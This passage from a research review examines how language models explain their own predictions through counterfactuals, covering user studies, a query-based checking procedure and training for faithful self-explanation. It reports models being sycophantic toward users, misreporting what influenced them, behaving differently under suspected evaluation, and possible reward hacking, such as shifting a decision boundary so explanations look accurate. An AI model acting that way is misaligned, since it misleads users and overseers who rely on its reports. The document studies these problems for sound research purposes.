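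Nearly all of the advantage came from ratings of parchment colour, which matters for some documents and not for others. Ratings of the year, which the AI ignored, did not differ significantly between groups. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that alterfactuals teach people what is irrelevant. It does suggest that people who see only counterfactuals can misjudge a feature whose influence depends on another feature. Cholesterol might be such a feature in a heart disease model.

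Two problems make even this conclusion tentative. The researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so the groups were no longer random. Judging from their statistics, this left only about 45 people in the three explanation groups, and perhaps 11 in the group that saw both types. They also report no significant difference in predictions (p = 0.217), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so one of these figures must be wrong.

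### What people expect a counterfactual to look like

A reader's conclusions from an SCE depend partly on whether they see it as a borderline case or a clear example of the other outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on this by having people make counterfactuals themselves. They asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, so that the network would label each one correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. Four algorithms edited the same images.

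The students made larger changes than three of the four algorithms, and their results looked like typical examples of the correct digit. Students who had to keep their changes as small as possible edited less than the others, but still more than those three algorithms. The network gave the intended digit an average probability of 0.94 in the students' versions, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 in the algorithms' versions. In a pilot, five people edited rough sketches, including one of a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom. People added rotor blades to it, while the algorithms that produced an answer changed a few pixels almost invisibly.

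If readers expect counterfactuals like the ones people make, a clinician might treat a self-generated counterfactual explanation (SCE) of 110 mmHg as a clear case of low risk and not as the threshold. When an SCE overshoots the threshold, this expectation would keep the clinician from mistaking its value for the threshold. But when the model tries to make the smallest change, its SCEs usually fall short of the threshold, and the same expectation would lead the clinician to see a value that the model still rates as high risk as clearly low risk.

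Delaney and colleagues did not test this inference from how people write counterfactuals to how they read them. They also asked the students to help the program, and giving a clear example is a sensible way to do that. Someone trying to show where a program's decision changes might edit much less.

### Mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the world

Even a valid SCE can give its reader a false belief about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The study used nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, and a few seem unrelated to it, such as owning an office plant.

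The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. A control group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor. One said that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each characteristic to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

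People who had read counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). But compared with the prediction group, they did not think the factors were better predictors of salary. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have made the factors look like causes of high pay, not just signs of it. The effect was small overall (η² = 0.03, so group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings). It was absent for education and employment sector, perhaps because most participants already believed these affect pay.

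The wording of the task may have contributed. Participants had just read that Tom wanted to know how to earn more, so they could reasonably assume that the information they received was relevant to this. But many people who use SCEs in practice have similar goals. A patient who asks what would have led to a low-risk prediction probably wants to know how to stay healthy.

Tešić and Hahn tested a correction in a second experiment with 271 participants. Half of each group read a note that correlation does not imply causation. Those in the explanation group were also told that the explanations were about correlations the system had found, not about what actually raises salaries. With the note, people who had read counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who had only seen the prediction. Without it, they were again more willing.

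The note worked, but the conditions were favourable, since participants read it on its own page and saw it again before answering. The experiment doesn't show whether they would remember it a week later, or heed it in a standard disclaimer under every answer.

This result applies to SCEs better than most of the others, since the error does not depend on how the counterfactual was produced or whether it is valid. Language models may even make the error more likely, because a chatbot that predicts heart disease also gives medical advice, often in the same conversation and tone, whereas the salary system in the experiment only made predictions. Giving the changed input back to the model cannot reveal the error, because this tests only the claim about the model. The participants predicted Tom's prospects, not the system's answers, so the experiment provides no evidence that counterfactuals distorted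 their understanding of the system.

### Wrong explanations and predictions of the system

The most controlled evidence on wrong explanations comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 200 people predicted how an AI would sort wavy curves into two classes. The class depended only on whether one short section of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that section hard to find, so the explanation was a coloured overlay that highlighted it. The researchers wrote the sorting rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

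One group saw overlays in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the overlay sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the section that mattered. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, which gave these results:

| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
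| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%, so people with the two least correct overlays learned almost nothing. The comparison between the 100% and 85% correct overlays was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Even among people given correct explanations, only 23 of 51 reached 80% accuracy or more, and many of the others stayed near chance.

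People who had learned little often did not realise it. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% at 55% overlap, compared with 59% when the overlay was correct. Self-rated understanding correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, and only modestly.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the shifted overlays did harm or simply failed to help, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the overlays did not push people towards consistently wrong predictions. But most people in those two groups had formed a wrong mental model of the AI, and described a rule it did not use, such as the overall trend of the curve.

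The percentages in the table don't show how many SCEs must be valid before readers can learn from them. Every overlay in the 70% group was partly wrong, whereas a model with 70% validity would give seven valid SCEs for every three invalid ones. An SCE also specifies an outcome, while an overlay shows only where to look. The weak link between feeling informed and being informed probably does carry over to SCEs. Hong and Roth's participants also showed it with rationales.

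### Wrong explanations, beliefs about the task, and trust

Several experiments paired AI advice with a wrong explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify architectural styles with help from an AI that gave written explanations. When the advice was right but the explanation was wrong, people picked up the faulty reasoning. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, wrong explanations lowered performance both while people worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even though the AI's advice was accurate, and called this an "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI).

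These errors are about buildings and puzzles, not about the AI. A clinician could make the same kind of error by reading an SCE that needlessly changes the patient's age, then giving age too much weight when judging the next patient without the model. Baer and colleagues point out that such experiments measure how well people do the task with AI support, so the effects might come from changes in trust rather than from a mistaken idea of how the system works.

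Language models can also write persuasive reasons for false claims. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) finds that such explanations can amplify belief in misinformation. Neither a habit of careful reflection nor a person's level of trust in AI reliably protected participants. They did find an explanation less credible when its reasons, even if true, would not support the conclusion. Checking for this helps little with an invalid SCE, which usually has no logical flaw. For example, lower blood pressure is a good reason to predict lower risk, and the only error is in the model's claim about what it would predict at a particular reading.

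The evidence on trust is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations lowered it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave some participants plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer of them followed the AI than in a group that received no explanation, and people generally preferred their own intuitions. Most people feel able to judge a pop song, so a reason they disagree with may make them less willing to follow the AI, but they have no comparable intuition about where a language model's threshold lies.

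An inspector who came to trust the model less would not necessarily understand it better. A clinician who finds an SCE odd and stops using the model may still not understand how the model produces its outputs.

### How an inspector's position differs

Most of these participants were laypeople recruited online for a single short session, whereas inspectors may know much more about the subject. Baer and colleagues mention an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which wrong explanations of bird identifications harmed non-experts most. A clinician would likewise reject an SCE in which higher blood pressure leads to lower risk, but could not tell from medical knowledge where the model's own boundary lies. So expertise should help most with errors that are also medically implausible. These are probably a minority, since models tend to change features in sensible directions.

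Participants also had far more practice than an inspector usually gets. Warren and colleagues provided 40 explanations and Baer and colleagues 20, each followed by the system's actual decision. In Baer and colleagues' study, only the group with fully correct explanations rose above chance during training, so feedback alone did not make up for wrong explanations. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) tested whether counterfactuals for groups of similar cases help more than counterfactuals for single cases. Accuracy improved with practice in every condition, and the differences between conditions were modest. An inspector who reads one SCE and never sees the model's answer to the changed input gets neither the practice nor the feedback.

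Unlike these participants, an inspector can question the system. The participants could not enter a blood alcohol case or a curve of their own and see the result. Someone with access to a language model can test an SCE within seconds. After a successful test, they are in much the same position as the people who saw real answers in Alipour and colleagues' first task, who still mispredicted about a third of the changes.

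## Can misleading counterfactuals be caught or prevented?

An inspector who can query the model can catch an invalid SCE with one query. Catching one that overshoots takes about five more queries for a single numerical feature, and finding what an SCE left out takes far more work. Preventing the errors has proved harder. Researchers have given models a way to test themselves and have rewarded them for naming what influenced their answers, but they have rarely tried to produce better SCEs.

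### A checking procedure

Take the invented heart disease model again. It predicts high risk for a man with a blood pressure of 135 mmHg, and its SCE is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The clinician can check this in four steps:

1. Resubmit the description with 110 in a fresh conversation, where the earlier exchange cannot affect the answer.
2. Ask again in several different wordings, to see whether the prediction is stable.
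3. Try readings between 110 and 135, to find where the prediction changes.
4. Put the blood pressure back to 135 and vary what the SCE did not mention: cholesterol, age and sex.

Testing a few rewordings reveals only large instabilities. If the model gave the opposite prediction 20% of the time, five independent queries would all agree with the SCE about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The automated investigations in *Would this change your answer?* therefore collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Even then, if half the responses are "low risk", the true rate could be from about 32% to 68%.

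Finding the threshold is cheap because the clinician can halve the range with each query. The model predicts low risk at 110 and high risk at 135, so the clinician tries 122, roughly halfway. The model predicts low risk, which means the change lies between 122 and 135. The next queries are 128 (high), 125 (low), 126 (low) and 127 (low). After five queries, the clinician knows that the prediction changes between 127 and 128. For a gap of n steps, the number of queries needed is at most

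log₂ n, rounded up

Here n is 25 and log₂ 25 is about 4.6, so five queries are enough, whereas trying every reading in turn could take 24. A gap of 1,000 steps would need ten queries. If the model's answers vary near the threshold, the clinician has to repeat each query, and asking each one ten times would bring the total to 50.

The halving search assumes that the prediction changes only once in the range. In the credit example from Barocas and colleagues, a search between zero and three years in a job would correctly find the change at two years but would not show that the decision changes back at five. The search also has to start from a valid counterfactual, so if the SCE fails the first check, the clinician must find a valid one before starting the search.

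### Why the cost grows

Searching four features separately would take only about 20 queries if each had a similar range. But the smallest sufficient change might combine a slightly lower blood pressure with slightly lower cholesterol, and separate searches would miss it. To find such combinations, the clinician could run a halving search over 40 steps of cholesterol for each of the 24 blood pressure readings between 110 and 135. Each search takes up to six queries, for a total of up to 144. Repeating this for 30 possible ages would take up to 4,320. A cleverer search would need fewer queries, but each added feature still multiplies the number of combinations.

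*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) treats finding the smallest change as a problem in complexity theory. If such a problem is NP-hard, probably no algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. People often accept a change within a fixed factor of the smallest one instead. An inspector can often do the same, since knowing that the threshold is 8 to 16 mmHg away is much better than believing it is 25.

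An edit to ordinary text usually can't be halved, because no word lies exactly midway between "dull" and "engaging". There are also very many possible edits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 100-word review has about a million single-word replacements and about 500 billion ways to replace two words.

An inspector can still shorten an SCE that works by undoing its edits one at a time, restoring an edit only if the model's decision changes back without it. This takes only ten queries for an SCE with ten edits, compared with 1,022 to test every partial version. If two edits are each enough alone, this method keeps one of them, whereas undoing each while the other is in place would make both look unnecessary. The result may not be the smallest change, because a completely different edit might be smaller.

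Another language model can do much of this work. In *Would this change your answer?*, an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. An independent judge then reviews how well the experiments support the explanation. One investigation found that a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", an edit few inspectors would have thought to try, the story stayed a comedy.

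An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. This is affordable for an audit, but too slow and expensive to run on every chatbot answer. The investigator can also draw the wrong conclusion when an edit changes several things at once, so the study treats the measured effects of edits as reliable, but not the investigator's explanations.

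The study also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace these queries. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools tested improved its estimates for either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never explained how they were related. One tool's outputs explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

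### What a passed check leaves unknown

After completing all four steps, the clinician knows what the model predicts for this patient and for the variations tested. The threshold may differ for a patient with other cholesterol levels. It may also differ in the hospital's own software, which could add hidden instructions to each request or switch to a newer version of the model.

A passed check also does not show how the model reached its decision. Kalyvas and colleagues recommend treating SCEs as evidence about behaviour and not as direct access to a model's reasoning. Some possible influences on a decision are hard to test by editing the input. For example, a model may behave differently because it suspects that someone is evaluating it, and the prompt may contain no phrase that an inspector could remove to take away the suspicion.

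### Letting a model query a copy of itself

A model could run some of these checks before it answers. For example, Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a tool for questioning a fresh copy of themselves. Answers from a copy that did not know a person's race and gender improved both models' decisions.

The models did not use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Most of Qwen's messages to its copy still revealed the person's gender through pronouns, and some left out the question the copy was meant to answer. The improvement in decisions comes from a separate test in which the researchers supplied the answer to a correctly edited prompt, so it shows what the tool could achieve if models used it well.

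A second experiment tested whether the models favoured the user in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Swapping the labels changed the log-odds of supporting a given side by an average of 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user by 5.94.

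The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy that saw neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. (For Qwen, the paper reports 94% and 89%, but also an overall rate of 85%, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same cases.) Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the original labels remained in the conversation and may still have influenced the answer, as earlier context does in tests of SCEs, so the models could have favoured the user without intending to please.

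These experiments measured decisions, not explanations, but they leave a record that an inspector can read, including the exact prompt sent to the copy and the copy's answer. A model with the same tool could test a proposed SCE, run the halving search in five more calls and report the threshold it found. Christian and Mazor did not try this, and it would make each answer slower and more expensive.

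*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested a similar cycle of writing, checking and revising, but the language model was explaining a separate text classifier, BERT, instead of itself. If an edit did not change BERT's decision to the target, the language model received feedback and tried again. The table compares a single attempt by Qwen3-32B with revision guided by its own written feedback. Similarity measures how close the edited text is in meaning to the original.

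| Task | Decision changed, one attempt | Decision changed, with revision | Similarity, one attempt | Similarity, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 68% | 98% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| News topics | 16% | 73% | 0.86 | 0.54 |

On news topics, the extra successes came with much larger changes to the text. Wang and colleagues also found it essential to stop at the first success, because further revisions could make a valid counterfactual invalid again. The first valid counterfactual may not be minimal, so a model explaining itself this way would still need to shrink its SCE afterwards. However, it would not need to predict its own behaviour well, because the check would reject invalid counterfactuals.

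### Training models to mention what influenced them

Training could help where nobody has time to run checks. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to recognise and mention words that had changed their decisions. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decides that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might decide that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the decision, but should not present it as a reason if the decision stayed the same.

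The researchers used two types of insertion. One was a random word that fitted the grammar, and the other was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They scored explanations with a metric called Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision (influence) and whether the explanation mentioned it (mention). Let a be the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention and b the number they omit. Let c be the number of insertions without influence that they mention and d the number they omit. The correlation is then

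φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose 50 insertions changed the decision and 50 did not, and the explanations mention 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Phi-CCT is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 = 0.6. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0 means that whether an explanation mentions an insertion is unrelated to whether the insertion changed the decision.

Supervised training on correct yes/no answers taught the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their decision. For random words, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. The trained models could answer direct questions about an influence, but when they had to explain a decision, they still failed to mention the influential words and often wrote that these words had not affected them.

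Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that mentioned an influential insertion or left out one without influence. For random words, Phi-CCT reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For hints about the answer, it rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If mentions and omissions were wrong equally often, a score of 0.664 would mean that about one explanation in six was still wrong.

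The paper gives the same two scores for hints as for supervised training, matching to three decimal places for both models. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one pair may be a copying error, and the scores for hints need checking. The results for random words do not have this problem.

The improvement carried over to new datasets better than to new types of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on hints, a weak but positive result. Training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction.

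Cheah and colleagues checked for several ways of earning the reward without describing influence accurately:

- Always or never mentioning the insertion. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions were influential, which means that either strategy would earn the reward only half the time and give no correlation.
- Writing very little, to avoid mentioning the wrong thing. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. This may make them more accurate about the insertion but less informative about everything else.
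- Copying the prompt, so that the explanation contains the inserted word by default. They measured the share of words in each explanation that also appeared in the prompt, and found no significant increase among correct mentions.

Before training, the researchers determined which insertions were influential, and they did not update these labels as the models changed. The paper states in one place that the final scores used the trained models' decisions, and in another that they used the original models' decisions. If the second statement is right, a high score could mean that a model had learned to describe how it behaved before training.

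Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that outdated labels need not have this effect. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a particular part of the prompt were removed. They took the labels from the model before training and used a penalty to discourage changes in its other behaviour. Where its behaviour changed anyway, its explanations usually matched the new behaviour instead of the labels (79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals). Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much their models' behaviour changed, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

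### Training the reasoning to support predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a reader's predictions as the training signal. They added a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and had a model reason through it and answer. A second language model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it stated the cue's influence more accurately. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

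For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the reader initially detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer to a question about sentence pairs. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other cases. Simply asking models for more faithful reasoning worked much less well.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model noted her opinion but justified answering "no" by saying that taking a donut is a minor matter. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to her perspective, and still answered "no". Her opinion still influenced the answer after training, but the influence was now visible in the model's reasoning.

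Hase and Potts report a gain of only about 2 points when the test questions were ordinary variations on the original instead of the same question without a cue. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning, so the reasoning had not become more useful. They also found that training on cues did not improve performance on ordinary variations.

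Cues against an answer were also difficult. The researchers scored the reader by the geometric mean of how often it detected a real influence and how often it correctly found none. For the largest Qwen model they tested, training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues supporting an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

### Has anyone trained models to write better SCEs?

Most of this training improves rationales or teaches models to predict the effect of a change that someone else has chosen, so the model doesn't have to find a change itself. *Would this change your answer?* came closer by training models on full explanations of their behaviour, some of which suggested edits that would alter it. For cases outside the training data, the resulting explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits. The same explanations misled stronger models because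 they often contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were wrong.

The nearest attempt is *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which trained models on constructed explanations in three styles, including SCEs. Training made explanations more faithful in almost all tasks and styles. This suggests that training can improve validity. However, requiring an edit to change the label does not by itself encourage small edits, and models already produce valid SCEs easily when they can make large changes.

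Researchers could train models with a reward for validity and minimality together, using small tables like those Mayne and colleagues built. They would have to check that the model was learning where its decision boundary is, not moving the boundary somewhere easier to describe. A model could earn the reward by switching its prediction to high risk at exactly 130 for every patient, which would make its SCEs accurate but its medical predictions worse.
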